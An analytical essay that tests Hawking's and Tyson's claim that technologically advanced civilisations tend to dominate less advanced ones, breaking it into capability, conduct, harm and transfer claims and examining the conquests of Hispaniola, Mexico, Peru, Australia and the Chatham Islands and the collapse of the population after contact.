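# Do advanced civilisations tend to dominate less advanced ones? The Hawking and Tyson argument and the evidence from human history

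## What Hawking and Tyson claimed

Many people believe that when a technologically advanced civilisation meets a less advanced one, the advanced one takes control and the other suffers as a result. They base this belief mostly on the European conquest of the Americas and Australia. Scientists and writers use it to predict how humans would fare against extraterrestrial visitors and, more recently, against AI systems more capable than humans. Its best-known advocate was the British theoretical physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared a visit by aliens to Christopher Columbus's landing in the Americas. Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who directs the Hayden Planetarium in New York, has stated the historical rule more broadly than Hawking did, but he doubts that we can learn much about aliens from it.

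### Hawking's warning

Hawking used the Columbus comparison for at least twenty years, and others had used it before him. An early version closes his lecture *Life in the Universe* (1996), in which he considered four explanations for why no aliens have visited Earth. He preferred the explanation that intelligent life exists elsewhere but has overlooked humans. In that case, he thought, humans should be wary of answering a signal until they have developed further, because meeting a more advanced civilisation "might be a bit like the original inhabitants of America meeting Columbus".

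Elsewhere in the lecture, Hawking argued that aggression, by which he meant subjugating or killing other people and taking what they had, gave humans a survival advantage for most of their past. He also described machines that could land on a planet, mine it for material, build copies of themselves and send the copies on to other stars. But he expected humans to learn to modify instincts such as aggression, and he thought a species that first redesigned itself to reduce the risk of self-destruction would probably spread to other stars. If so, the species that reach other stars may be the ones that have reduced their aggression, at least towards each other. Hawking did not discuss what this would mean for his warning.

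In *Why We Should Go Into Space*, a lecture for NASA's fiftieth anniversary, Hawking (2008) used the same voyage for the opposite purpose, to argue for space exploration. He compared humans to the explorers, saying that Europeans before 1492 might well have called Columbus's expedition a waste of money, yet it made a profound difference to the Old World.

Hawking's warning reached a mass audience through *Into the Universe with Stephen Hawking*, a four-part Discovery Channel series that began airing in the United States on 25 April 2010 and in Britain on 9 May, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Don't talk to aliens, warns Stephen Hawking* (2010). Hawking thought that most extraterrestrial life would resemble microbes or small animals, the Associated Press reported in *Stay home ET. Stephen Hawking* (2010). He thought a few species might be intelligent, though, and that trying to contact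 them was "a little too risky". If they came here, the outcome "would be much as when Columbus landed in America", as Heussner quoted him for ABC News in *Stephen Hawking* (2010).

Hawking also suggested why visitors might behave badly. He imagined a civilisation that has used up its home planet's resources and lives in massive ships. In *If Aliens Exist, They May Come to Get Us, Stephen Hawking Says*, Moskowitz quoted him as saying that such aliens might become nomads, "looking to conquer and colonize whatever planets they could reach", and that it would make sense for them to strip each planet for material to build more ships. More ships reach more planets, so the process has no obvious stopping point. Hawking cited humanity as evidence that intelligent life could take this path, saying "We only have to look at ourselves".

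This argument does not depend on the Columbus comparison. The nomads would act out of need and would not have to bear humans any ill will. The argument is weakest on why they would need anything from Earth. In the same series Hawking suggested that an advanced species might surround a star with millions of mirrors and collect all its energy, and it is hard to see why a species with that much power would run short of anything found here. A reader of the blog Centauri Dreams (2010) made the similar objection that planets hold nothing unique except the products of living things, which a species that can cross interstellar space could presumably make for itself.

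Hawking returned to the subject in *Stephen Hawking's Favorite Places*, a 2016 CuriosityStream documentary (Cosmic Log, *Stephen Hawking tours 5 favorite cosmic places*, 2016). He said that humans might one day receive a signal from a planet like Gliese 832c, which might be habitable, and should be wary of answering. *Stephen Hawking Is Still Afraid of Aliens* quotes him as saying that meeting an advanced civilisation "could be like Native Americans encountering Columbus".

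Hawking's wording was stronger in 2010 ("would be much as") than in 1996 ("might be a bit like") or 2016 ("could be like"). The weaker versions are enough to support his practical advice, because even a modest chance of losing everything can justify not answering a signal. Ian O'Neill, a producer at Discovery News, told Heussner that Hawking's view was one-sided because there was "an equal chance of meeting a friendly race". But an equal chance of meeting an unfriendly one would be a strong reason for caution. SETI researchers, who search for signals from extraterrestrial intelligence, replied chiefly that Earth's broadcasts have already revealed its position.

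### Tyson's answer

CNN asked Tyson about the warning within days. He did not dismiss it as blind speculation, but he thought it reflected human fears more than anything about aliens. In the passages The Mary Sue (2010) transcribed, he called Hawking's stories "a mirror held up back to us", meaning that people fear visitors would treat humans as humans treat each other. He said aliens would have different chemistry, motives and intentions, and asked, "Who are we to extrapolate what we are to them?"

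Tyson stated the historical rule most bluntly in *Neil deGrasse Tyson Responds to Stephen Hawking's Take on Aliens*, from episode 919 of the Joe Rogan Experience. He said that any time a more advanced civilisation has come upon a less technologically advanced one, "it did not bode well for the less advanced civilization". He cited the arrival of Europeans in North America, the Spanish in South America and the British in Australia. Tyson said that knowing about these cases led Hawking to suspect that aliens would be exactly the same. Tyson himself said he had been given no reason to think that all life in the universe shares humans' violent attitudes.

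Rogan objected that technology advances through competition, which rewards ruthlessness, so perhaps any species that reaches the stars is ruthless too. Tyson replied with an argument he credited to others, that the urge to colonise a galaxy limits itself. Settlers who want more planets raise children who also want more planets. Eventually the nearest desirable planet belongs to another branch of the same species, and the branches go to war. Filling a galaxy requires an orderly division of territory, and a species that can keep to one may not want to colonise at all.

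The argument is less reassuring than it sounds. It implies a limit on how far a quarrelsome species can spread, but Earth might lie well inside that limit. Spain and Britain, the conquerors in two of Tyson's examples, fought each other repeatedly while they built their empires, and their rivalry did not protect the people whose land they wanted.

Tyson returned to the subject in May 2026 with the book *Take Me to Your Leader* and an essay in the New York Times. Swanson (2026) quoted the essay in *Would You Want Aliens to Meet Neil deGrasse Tyson?*, a hostile review from the anti-war group World BEYOND War. In the quoted passages, Tyson wrote that stories about evil aliens rest on "what we know about humans", and that history has "no shortage of technologically advanced cultures that commit rampant violence against less-advanced ones". Swanson objected that some human societies have never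 waged war, and that Americans too readily describe their own government's conduct as human nature.

In the opening pages of *Take Me to Your Leader*, Tyson (2026) infers that visitors from outside the solar system would be "more advanced than we are, in every way" because they had managed to get here. He leaves their intentions open, saying they might come to plunder or out of curiosity. In an NHPR interview, *Astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson talks about his book* (2026), he said that becoming the aliens' pets could be humanity's best option, since most other scenarios people have imagined go badly for the side with the lesser technology. That remark sounds close to Hawking's view, but it concerns the scenarios people imagine, and Tyson has complained since 2010 that people imagine aliens in their own likeness.

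The two men agree about the past, and Tyson is if anything gloomier about humans. On his StarTalk podcast, he said that even identical people on a single island would find ways to kill one another (transcript by The Singju Post, 2026). He and Hawking disagree about whether the past is evidence of how aliens would behave. Hawking treated human conduct as a small sample of how intelligent life behaves, while Tyson thinks it shows only how humans behave. Tyson's position gives no reason to expect kindness from aliens either. If nobody knows how an alien would act, Hawking's caution may still be sensible, though for a different reason from the one he gave.

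### Four claims inside the argument

The argument from Columbus to aliens combines four claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

- The capability claim is that the more advanced side is usually able to overpower the less advanced one.
- The conduct claim is that the more advanced side usually uses that ability.
- The harm claim is that the less advanced side usually ends up much worse off, whether or not anyone intended it.
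- The transfer claim is that what holds between human societies also holds between humans and extraterrestrials or advanced AI.

The claim about capability can fail on its own, as when a fleet can shell a port but cannot feed an army a few days' march inland, even though its commanders would conquer the country if they could. The claim about conduct fails when a state could overrun a people but leaves them alone. Another reader of Centauri Dreams gave the example of an island off the coast of India whose inhabitants attack anyone who approaches, and whom the rest of the world has largely left alone.

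Harm is distinct from both. A conqueror may replace the king, collect the same taxes and leave ordinary life much as it was, while traders who want only water and timber may bring a disease that kills half the population. Harm also depends on when one measures it, because the generation that met the newcomers may have fared very differently from its descendants three centuries later.

The middle step is easy to get wrong, and a little arithmetic helps. Domination is lasting control of another group's territory, government or survival; winning a battle does not amount to it, and neither does trading on good terms. For the more advanced side to dominate, it must be able to and must also choose to:

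P(domination) = P(able) × P(uses it, given able)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the advanced side is able to dominate in 70 per cent of contacts and does so in 70 per cent of those. The capability and conduct claims are then both true, and yet domination follows in only 49 per cent of contacts. Harm has two routes:

P(harm) = P(harm, given domination) × P(domination) + P(harm, given no domination) × P(no domination)

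If 90 per cent of dominated societies and half of the rest end up much worse off, the total is about 70 per cent. On these figures, advanced civilisations do not usually dominate less advanced ones, but contact is still usually a disaster for the less advanced side. Taken literally, Tyson's "did not bode well" and Hawking's "didn't turn out very well" are both statements about harm.

The transfer claim can fail even if the other three hold for every human case on record. All the human cases involve members of one species, with the same bodily needs and much the same minds, so the weaker side could often learn the stronger side's tools and bargain with it. An encounter with aliens might have none of these features. Centauri Dreams argued that humans have only their own history to work with and no template for meeting entirely different beings. An alien visit could also be a catastrophe even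 if the historical rule is false, for instance because the difference in technology was far larger than any between two human societies.

The comparison with human history can also hold in part. A ship that has crossed interstellar space is good evidence of its builders' capability but almost no evidence of their motives. Tyson expects visitors to be ahead of us in every way but leaves their intentions open. In effect, he accepts the comparison for capability and doubts it for conduct, and his disagreement with Hawking is mostly about conduct.

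### What "advanced" has to mean

The rule that the more advanced side wins is circular if a side counts as advanced because it won. Suppose a herding people on horseback overruns a kingdom with walled cities, writing and cannon. A defender of the rule could reply that mounted archery was the superior military technology, so the more advanced side still won. If that reply is always allowed, no outcome could count against the rule, and we could not use it to predict the next encounter.

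One can avoid this circularity by listing the technology each side had in use at the time of contact, such as metal tools, firearms, ocean-going ships and writing, before looking at what happened. Contact here means the first sustained meeting of two societies that had little or no earlier knowledge of each other. The more advanced society is the one with more capable technology at that point, which implies nothing about the worth of its people or culture. Tyson's most recent wording, in BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Neil deGrasse Tyson wants you to be ready for an alien encounter*, refers to one part of civilisation having "more technology or power than another". Power is close to being the ability to win, so including it makes the argument circular again.

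It is also hard to measure how advanced a society is, because technology does not advance along a single line. A society that can cross an ocean may know less than its hosts about growing food where it lands. Tyson overlooks this when he infers superiority "in every way" from interstellar travel. Historians must decide how much weight to give cannon relative to, say, irrigation, and a historian who decides this after learning who won can make the argument circular again without noticing.

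### "Always", "usually" and the range of outcomes

Tyson has stated both a strong and a weak version of the rule. To Rogan he said "any time" and "never", a version that one well-documented exception would refute. In the New York Times he wrote "no shortage", which a handful of conquests would satisfy, however rare they were. The version worth testing lies between the two: in more than half of contacts, the more advanced side dominates, or the less advanced side ends up much worse off. Testing it requires a list of contacts that wasn't compiled by starting from famous conquests, as a list headed by the Americas and Australia tends to be. It also requires a comparison with contacts between roughly equal societies, because these have often gone badly for one side too.

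Contacts between unequal societies can end in five broad ways:

- Destruction: the less advanced society ceases to exist as a functioning society, because its people die, scatter or become too few to carry it on.
- Conquest: its people survive, and the newcomers control their territory and government.
- Partial control: the newcomers hold some of the territory or some powers of government, such as ports or customs revenue, and local rulers keep the rest.
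- Independence kept: the less advanced society keeps its land and government, whether through force, distance, bargaining or the newcomers' lack of interest.
- Conquest by the less advanced side.

Destruction and conquest are full domination. Partial control is a mixed case and should be counted separately, because counting it as conquest would support Hawking's comparison much more than counting it as independence. A count can include conquests by the less advanced side only if somebody measured how advanced each side was before the fighting started. Each outcome also needs a date, because a society may hold off newcomers for a century, lose its ports in the next and its government in the one after that.

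## The conquests the argument rests on: the Caribbean, Mexico, Peru, Australia and the Chatham Islands

Hawking and Tyson took their examples from a few famous conquests. We can't use famous cases to estimate how often contact ends in conquest, but historians have studied these closely enough to work out how the more advanced side won and how much its technology helped. Five things could have contributed: weapons, horses and ships; local allies; divisions among the people under attack; what each side knew about the other; and what the newcomers wanted.

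Europeans carried out four of the five conquests below. In the fifth, Māori from New Zealand invaded the Chatham Islands, whose people shared their ancestry. Neither Hawking nor Tyson used this conquest as an example.

### Hispaniola

Columbus reached Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, in December 1492. The society he found there was entirely different from the ones Marco Polo had described in Asia, according to *The politics of forced Indian labour in La Española 1493–1520* (Moya Pons, 2015). The island's people, the Taíno, farmed and fished under several independent chiefs and had no iron, guns or horses.

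Columbus's flagship ran aground at Christmas. A chief named Guacanagarí helped him save the cargo, and Columbus sailed home, leaving 39 men in a fort built from the ship's timbers. When he returned in November 1493, all 39 were dead. They had European weapons, but they had quarrelled among themselves and robbed their neighbours, and they could not call for help.

On this second voyage Columbus brought 17 ships and more than a thousand people, and he was soon at war with the chiefs of the interior. In 1495 he marched against them with some 200 foot soldiers, 20 horsemen, a pack of war dogs and Guacanagarí's warriors. After his victory he demanded regular payments of gold. The Taíno could not find enough, and colonists increasingly took labour instead. Under the encomienda system that developed, the Crown assigned Taíno communities to individual Spaniards, who could make them work in mines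 and on farms but owed them protection and religious teaching in return.

Taíno resistance continued for decades. In 1503 the governor, Nicolás de Ovando, broke the western chiefdom of Xaraguá by killing its leaders at a gathering they held to welcome him. In 1519 a chief named Enriquillo led his followers into mountains where Spanish horses were of little use. He held out until 1533, when the Crown made peace and recognised his people's freedom.

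By then few Taíno remained. Their number had fallen to about 32,000 by 1514, according to Wikiwand's *Taíno genocide*, but the size of the 1492 population is disputed. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas claimed three to four million, which History Reclaimed, a campaigning website, considers an exaggeration meant to condemn the Spaniards. Cook (2002) called the scholarly argument over disease and population frequently acrimonious. The demographer Livi‐Bacci (2006) found in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* that conquerors, officials and missionaries of the time blamed forced labour, overwork, social disruption and war as well as disease.

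The Taíno did not entirely disappear, though. Historians have often quoted a letter in which Las Casas seems to say that the islands had lost all their people. A writer for Smithsonian magazine (2019) looked up the full text and found that it describes Taíno whom Spaniards still held in encomienda.

The colonists needed Taíno labour and did not set out to exterminate the Taíno. They destroyed Taíno society by exploiting it, while diseases that nobody on the island understood killed many of the same people. Horses and steel helped the colonists win battles, as did Guacanagarí's support and the rivalry between chiefs. But ships may have mattered most, because they let Columbus replace 39 dead men with more than a thousand others, while no Taíno chief could strike back at Spain.

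### Mexico

Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The Mexica, usually called the Aztecs in English, were the strongest power on the mainland. They lived in Tenochtitlan, a city on a lake island where Mexico City now stands, and with two partner cities they collected tribute from much of central Mexico. Tlaxcala, a confederation of perhaps 300,000 people, had stayed independent even though Aztec territory surrounded it.

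Cortés reached Tlaxcala in September with warriors from the Totonac people, who paid tribute to the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans thought the whole party were Aztec vassals and attacked. Bernal Díaz, who served under Cortés, wrote that 50,000 Tlaxcalans stopped the Spanish advance. Tlaxcala's leaders then allied with the Spanish. In November Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as the guest of its ruler, Moctezuma, and took him hostage.

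Spanish control of the city lasted about seven months. In May 1520, while Cortés was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado massacred Mexica nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés returned but could not restore control. On the night of 30 June he tried to lead his force out along a causeway, and the Mexica caught it on the way. Although the Spaniards had their horses, steel and cannon with them, the Mexica killed or captured about 4,000 Tlaxcalans and roughly 800 to 1,200 Spaniards, out of a Spanish force of between 1,000 and 2,000.

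Tlaxcala's leaders could have killed the survivors, but they took them in. Cortés spent much of the next year recruiting other enemies of the Mexica, including a faction from Texcoco, one of the two partner cities. He began the siege of Tenochtitlan on 26 May 1521 with about 900 to 1,300 Spanish infantry, 86 horsemen and 16 cannon. Estimates of his indigenous allies range from 50,000 to 200,000, so Spaniards made up roughly 0.5 to 3 per cent of the army.

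The besiegers also had 13 brigantines, small sailing warships they had built for the lake. With these they could attack the Mexica's canoes and cut off food to a city that smallpox had already weakened. Even so, the Mexica fought for eleven weeks. On 30 June they beat back an assault, capturing at least 40 Spaniards and killing or capturing about 2,000 of their allies. The city fell on 13 August.

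Cortés knew far more about the Mexica than they knew about him. His interpreter Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Nahuatl and Maya, helped him learn which peoples resented paying tribute, while Moctezuma had no informant who knew Cuba or Spain. But Stefan Rinke, whose work Dyck (2024) reviewed in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, argues that the Totonacs and Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because they found them useful for their own plans. He sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war between Mesoamerican peoples.

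### Peru and the capture of Atahualpa

The Inca empire ran from southern Colombia to northern Chile. According to the blogger Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* (2025), only about 100,000 of its eight to ten million inhabitants were ethnic Incas, who ruled the rest. They had conquered most of their subjects in the century before Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532. He arrived at the end of a civil war between two half-brothers. Huáscar was the acknowledged ruler in Cuzco, the capital, and Atahualpa commanded the northern frontier. Atahualpa's generals had just defeated and captured Huáscar.

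The economic historian Fourie, in *How did 168 Spanish Conquistadores Capture an Empire?*, lists other advantages Pizarro had. European diseases had arrived ahead of him, he had allied on his way inland with groups who disliked Atahualpa, and Atahualpa's best armies and generals were far away.

Jared Diamond, an American geographer, made what happened next famous in his bestseller *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). In its third chapter, *Collision at Cajamarca*, he set 168 Spaniards, a thousand miles from any reinforcements, against an emperor with an army of 80,000 around him. R. Alan Covey, an anthropologist who studies the Inca, thinks Diamond turned an act of treachery into a great battle. Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, described how it unfolded:

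- On 15 November 1532 Pizarro's horsemen visited Atahualpa's camp, a few miles outside the town of Cajamarca, with gifts and an offer to fight his enemies. Atahualpa agreed to meet Pizarro the next day. He gave the visitors maize beer, which by Inca custom marked them as his subjects.
- Meanwhile the Spaniards in the town put their cannon on a platform in the main square and hid horsemen in the buildings around it. They waited all night and most of the next day, so frightened that some of them wet themselves.
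- Late in the afternoon, nobles carried Atahualpa into the square on a litter, behind attendants who sang and cleared the road. Some of his retinue had slings, but his veteran soldiers were not with him.
- The friar Vicente de Valverde approached with a religious book and spoke about Catholicism. When Atahualpa rejected the book's authority, Pizarro gave the signal.
- The gunners fired and the horsemen charged the crowd. Spaniards cut down the men carrying the litter until it toppled, and Pizarro seized Atahualpa.

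No Spaniard died, but the Spanish eyewitnesses whom Diamond quotes put the dead at six or seven thousand. *Episode Two* of the PBS television series based on his book gives 7,000. Lower estimates range from two to three thousand.

Guns contributed little to Pizarro's victory at Cajamarca, because he had only a dozen and they were slow to load. In *The Conquest of the Incas*, an excerpt from his book, Diamond credits mainly steel swords and lances, which cut through quilted armour, and steel helmets and mail, which usually stopped the blows of Inca clubs. But Cajamarca is a poor test of either side's equipment, because the people in the square had hardly any weapons. An eyewitness Diamond cites wrote that "not one Indian raised a weapon against a Spaniard".

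Diamond argues that Atahualpa walked into the trap because he was poorly informed. An envoy had watched the Spaniards on the march and reported that they were not fighting men and that he could tie them all up with 200 helpers. Atahualpa also knew almost nothing about what Spaniards had done in Central America. Pizarro, in Diamond's account, copied the method Cortés had used in Mexico, and his society had written records of such tricks going back thousands of years.

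Covey finds the model in Europe. Spanish ballads celebrated knights who captured noblemen for ransom, and Spanish troops had recently profited from holding the king of France (in 1525) and the pope (in 1527). Pizarro could not read, but he could have heard about all of this. On either account, he knew of precedents for capturing Atahualpa, who had no reason to expect it.

Diamond and Covey also disagree about Atahualpa's position when Pizarro captured him. Diamond describes him as an absolute monarch whose subjects revered him as a sun god and obeyed him even after his capture. Covey describes him as a rebel warlord, and argues that Pizarro already knew Huáscar was the legitimate ruler and treated Atahualpa as emperor only after Atahualpa's men had murdered Huáscar. Atahualpa certainly had authority, since his people delivered a roomful of gold to buy his freedom. But when the Spaniards executed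 him anyway in July 1533, they crowned an Inca prince acceptable to the nobility. They were choosing a side in an existing conflict and did not yet control an empire.

Peoples who resented Inca rule, among them the Cañari, Chachapoya and Huanca, fought for the Spaniards on the way to Cuzco. The Spaniards entered the city in November 1533 but later nearly lost it. Manco Inca, whom Pizarro had installed as ruler, secretly raised an enormous army and besieged the city in May 1536. According to HistoryNet, the defenders were 196 Spaniards, about 500 Chachapoya and Cañari allies and a handful of slaves. They held out for about ten months.

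The siege of Cusco supports Diamond's view of Spanish arms better than any other episode, because Manco's soldiers were armed, expected a fight and greatly outnumbered the defenders. In *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7*, Cartwright (2022) calls the Spanish cavalry all but invincible, though he adds that reinforcements from across the Americas eventually relieved the city. The cavalry was much less formidable in narrow valleys. During the same uprising, Inca forces trapped and destroyed several Spanish relief columns in the mountains. Dyck notes that Covey's later book, *Inca Apocalypse*, also describes Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

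Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, a forested region north-west of Cuzco, where he and then his sons ruled an independent Inca state from 1537. In 1572, forty years after Cajamarca, the viceroy Francisco de Toledo sent an army to conquer it and executed its last ruler, Túpac Amaru.

### Do the allies refute the capability claim?

Diamond wrote that the Spaniards' weapons "would have assured an ultimate Spanish victory in any case". Restall took nearly the opposite view in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), arguing that African and indigenous fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that indigenous people saw the conquest as a civil war in which Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

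Many historians have since followed him. Dyck thinks scholars spent centuries on a misleading question when they asked how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. The Spaniards did not defeat them as a small group. Restall has criticised his own phrase "native allies", because local leaders often started the alliances and recruited the Spaniards. W. George Lovell and two co-authors called the conquest of Guatemala as much an indigenous enterprise as a Spanish one, and at times more so. Warriors from Tlaxcala and other Nahua cities far outnumbered the Spaniards there.

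One way to test the disagreement is to see how each partner fared without the other. Small Spanish forces without allies could do very badly, as the 39 men on Hispaniola did. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, by then a veteran of Mexico and Guatemala, led an expedition into what is now Ecuador to seize the northern end of the Inca empire. He forced people from Central America to come with him, and many of them froze to death in the Andes. When he got through, he found that a rival Spaniard had already founded a town at Quito. Another conquistador, Sebastián de Belalcázar, campaigned in the same region with thousands of Cañari warriors and succeeded. The comparison isn't clean, because Alvarado also chose a terrible route, but local allies would probably have warned him against it.

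Cortés's indigenous allies had not overthrown the Mexica on their own either. Tlaxcala had resisted for generations without coming close, but Tenochtitlan fell within about two years of Tlaxcala's alliance with Cortés.

A small force can have a large effect when two rivals are closely matched. Suppose one local coalition has a strength of 100, its enemy has 90, and the newcomers have 15. If the newcomers join the weaker side, it leads by 105 to 100, although they supply only a seventh of its strength. In that case, Restall is right about who did most of the fighting, but the newcomers still changed the result.

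The Spaniards were the junior partner but ended up in charge, partly because their allies had no common leader and were often rivals, so the Spaniards could deal with them one at a time. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya helped Alvarado defeat the neighbouring K'iche' and then had to fight him themselves. Spain could also keep sending people across the Atlantic, while its opponents could not attack it at home, so they risked more in each battle than Spain did. If newcomers have a 30 per cent chance of winning each attempt and can make five attempts, their chance of winning at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Cortés lost most of his army in 1520 and was back the following year, but the Mexica could not recover from a defeat on that scale.

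The role of the allies therefore refutes one version of the capability claim, that better weapons alone let a few hundred people overpower an empire. It doesn't refute a weaker version, that better technology gives newcomers an advantage they can multiply by recruiting local enemies of the ruling power. This version is less useful for prediction because it depends on the other side being divided. In Tlaxcala, the Spaniards' position changed between September and October 1519 because the Tlaxcalans decided to join Cortés, while Spanish technology stayed much the same.

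### Australia and Tasmania

The British founded a convict colony at Sydney in January 1788. They had no allied armies, and there was no empire to seize because several hundred Aboriginal peoples each had their own country and no central ruler could surrender for all of them. London instructed the colony's first governor to treat the inhabitants with kindness, but over the following century and a half, settlers occupied the land district by district, mostly to graze sheep and cattle, and killed many of the people who resisted or were in the way.

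The fullest record of mass killings is the University of Newcastle's *Colonial Frontier Massacres in Australia, 1788-1930* (2025), compiled by a team under the historian Lyndall Ryan. The team defined a massacre as the deliberate killing of six or more relatively undefended people in one operation. They chose six because hunting and foraging groups often had about twenty members, and losing six left the survivors less able to find food, raise children and defend themselves.

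Their final count is 438 sites and at least 10,657 deaths. An earlier version had 421 sites but 11,257 deaths. The death count fell because the team lowered some very large estimates that rested on weak evidence. The total is probably too low, because many attackers hid what they had done and the count excludes incidents with fewer than six deaths. In the University of Newcastle's *New evidence reveals Aboriginal massacres committed on extensive scale* (2022), the team estimated that massacres had killed more than 10,000 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and 168 others, a ratio of about sixty to one.

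The colonists' advantage in weapons grew over time. The standard musket of the early decades fired three shots in 45 seconds over a range of about 73 metres, and the user had to stand to load it. Before 1830 most attackers went on foot. Later they used horses to drive people out of their camps and chase them down, and from the 1860s they had rifles they could load lying down and fire over 274 metres. The average number of Aboriginal people killed in a massacre rose from 21 to 27 after 1860. Better rifles may explain some of this, but the frontier had also moved to northern Australia by then, so the two periods differ in place as well as in weapons.

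Tasmania was an early centre of the violence, which peaked there in the 1820s. In 1830 Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur sent about 2,000 soldiers, settlers and convicts in a line across the settled districts to trap the remaining Aboriginal people there, but they captured only two. Guns and numbers helped little against people who knew the country and could slip through the line. But years of killing had left very few survivors. Most soon gave themselves up to a government negotiator, and the colony shipped them to Flinders Island, where many died.

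Some Aboriginal men fought for the colonists as troopers in the Native Police, under white officers. The force was especially active in Queensland, where massacres peaked in the 1860s and 1870s. The Newcastle researchers count these troopers as colonists, so their totals do not show how much of the killing depended on Aboriginal recruits. The troopers made conquest easier, but they were not a force on the scale of Tlaxcala's armies. The settlers did not need one, because they rarely faced more than one small group at a time.

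Attackers and victims often knew each other, so ignorance of the other side cannot explain much of this violence. The researchers sort massacres into reprisals, such as those after someone had speared a settler or his cattle, and attacks of opportunity, such as clearing people off land before starting a farm. Whatever London had intended, soldiers, police or other agents of its colonial governments took part in about half of the massacres, and courts convicted and hanged attackers for only one, at Myall Creek in 1838.

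### The Chatham Islands

The Chatham Islands lie about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. The islands' inhabitants, the Moriori, came mainly from the New Zealand mainland around 1500, so they had been separated from the Māori for little more than three centuries when the two peoples met again. In the sixteenth century a Moriori chief, Nunuku-whenua, forbade killing in response to a period of bloodshed, and later generations kept his law.

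The mainland Māori had meanwhile begun to buy muskets from Europeans. In the Musket Wars, which began in 1806 or soon afterwards, tribes with muskets attacked rivals without them, and the fighting killed an estimated 20,000 to 40,000 people. Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, two tribes that had left their home district of Taranaki during these wars, heard from seafarers about islands with plenty of food and inhabitants who did not fight. In November and December 1835, about 900 of them, including women and children, crossed to the islands on a European ship, the *Lord Rodney*.

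The Moriori, who numbered about 1,700, met and agreed to keep Nunuku's law and offer the invaders peace and a share of the islands' resources. The invaders instead attacked, killed some 300 people and enslaved the rest. By the 1860s about 1,560 Moriori had died, and around a hundred were left.

The invaders got their ship and guns from a third society, but that does not affect the comparison, which depends on the tools each society was using at contact. Those tools may not have decided the outcome. Muskets made resistance more dangerous, but the Moriori outnumbered the invaders by almost two to one and chose on principle not to resist. Warriors with clubs might still have beaten people who would not fight back. The invaders mostly needed a ship, some knowledge of the islands and the will to take them. They had no local allies and did not need to exploit any division among the Moriori.

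The case is better evidence about how invaders behave. Neither common ancestry with the invaders nor an offer to share protected the Moriori. The same invaders could show restraint when they had reason to. Around 1840 Ngāti Mutunga fought Ngāti Tama for control of the harbour at Waitangi, where whaling ships came to trade, and each side seems to have held back because it had relatives on the other. Both sides also had muskets, so we can't tell how much of this restraint came from kinship and how much from fear.

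### The outcome of each case

All five cases ended in full domination.

| Case | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hispaniola | Destruction | By the mid-1500s |
| Mexico (the Mexica) | Conquest | 1521 |
| Peru (the Inca) | Conquest | 1572, after partial control from 1533 |
| Australia | Conquest | District by district, from 1788 to the early 1900s |
| Chatham Islands | Destruction | By the 1860s |

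A case can count as destruction even if some people survived. People of Taíno descent still live in the Caribbean, and a 2023 count recorded 1,806 Moriori. Tasmania would count as destruction if it had its own row, because so few people remained after the removals to Flinders Island.

The outcome in Mexico differed between peoples. The Mexica lost their empire and their capital. The Tlaxcalans had no more iron, gunpowder or horses than the Mexica, but they allied with the Spanish and kept their own local government and special privileges under Spanish rule for generations. Their case is closer to partial control by Spain than to conquest.

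## Population collapse after contact and the part played by disease

The Taíno were among the first of many peoples whose numbers collapsed after Europeans arrived. Across the Americas the indigenous population probably fell by about nine-tenths in little more than a century, and infectious disease seems to have killed more people than any other cause. This matters for Hawking's comparison because newcomers can spread a disease without meaning to. To judge how much of the collapse disease explains, we need to know the size of the population in 1492, which nobody counted at the time.

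### Estimating a population that nobody counted

Cortés entered central Mexico in 1519, but colonial officials there left tribute records only from the late 1540s and took their first full census in 1568. By then, a single smallpox epidemic had killed perhaps a third to a half of Mexico's people. Historians therefore reconstruct the earlier population from indirect evidence. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) reviewed the methods in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*.

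Historians can estimate a population from a tribute list by counting the households that paid, multiplying by the average household size, and adding an allowance for people who were exempt. Church registers record baptisms and deaths. Archaeologists count the remains of houses and estimate how many were occupied at the same time, or take the population density of a well-studied district and apply it to similar land elsewhere. Historians can also project backwards from a later census, but they then have to guess how many people died in between.

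Estimates of the population before contact can differ several-fold depending on the assumed death rate, which historians are also trying to find out. Suppose a census finds a million survivors. The original population was five million if 80 per cent had died, ten million if 90 per cent had died, and twenty million if 95 per cent had died.

Early twentieth-century scholars often treated the first colonial censuses as a fair guide to the population in 1492, and arrived at very low figures. Henry Dobyns assumed that the heavy losses in the Valley of Mexico had also occurred elsewhere, and estimated the hemisphere's population at 112 million. Most estimates for Hispaniola go back to Las Casas, but scholars working from his report have proposed populations from 60,000 to eight million.

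Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates for seven regions and gave them all equal weight. They added up every possible combination of one estimate per region, and the median total was 60.5 million people in 1492. The middle half of the totals lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million.

They had much less evidence for the number of survivors, because scholars had published only seven regional estimates for 1600 to 1650. They therefore used six million, the median of other researchers' estimates for the whole hemisphere in 1600. A fall from 60.5 million to six million is a loss of 90 per cent, and they gave a range of 87 to 92 per cent.

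The true uncertainty is wider than that range, which comes entirely from the starting figure. Six million survivors out of 44.8 million is a loss of 87 per cent, and six million out of 78.2 million is a loss of 92 per cent. But published figures for the survivors run from 4.5 to 14.4 million, depending partly on the year, and with 14.4 million survivors the loss would be 76 per cent. Pooling the estimates can't correct a mistake that many of them share. In *Numbers from Nowhere* (1998), the historian David Henige accused the "high counters", who proposed the largest populations, of misusing their evidence. The medical geographer Decker called his criticism necessary in *Devastation beyond germs* (2017).

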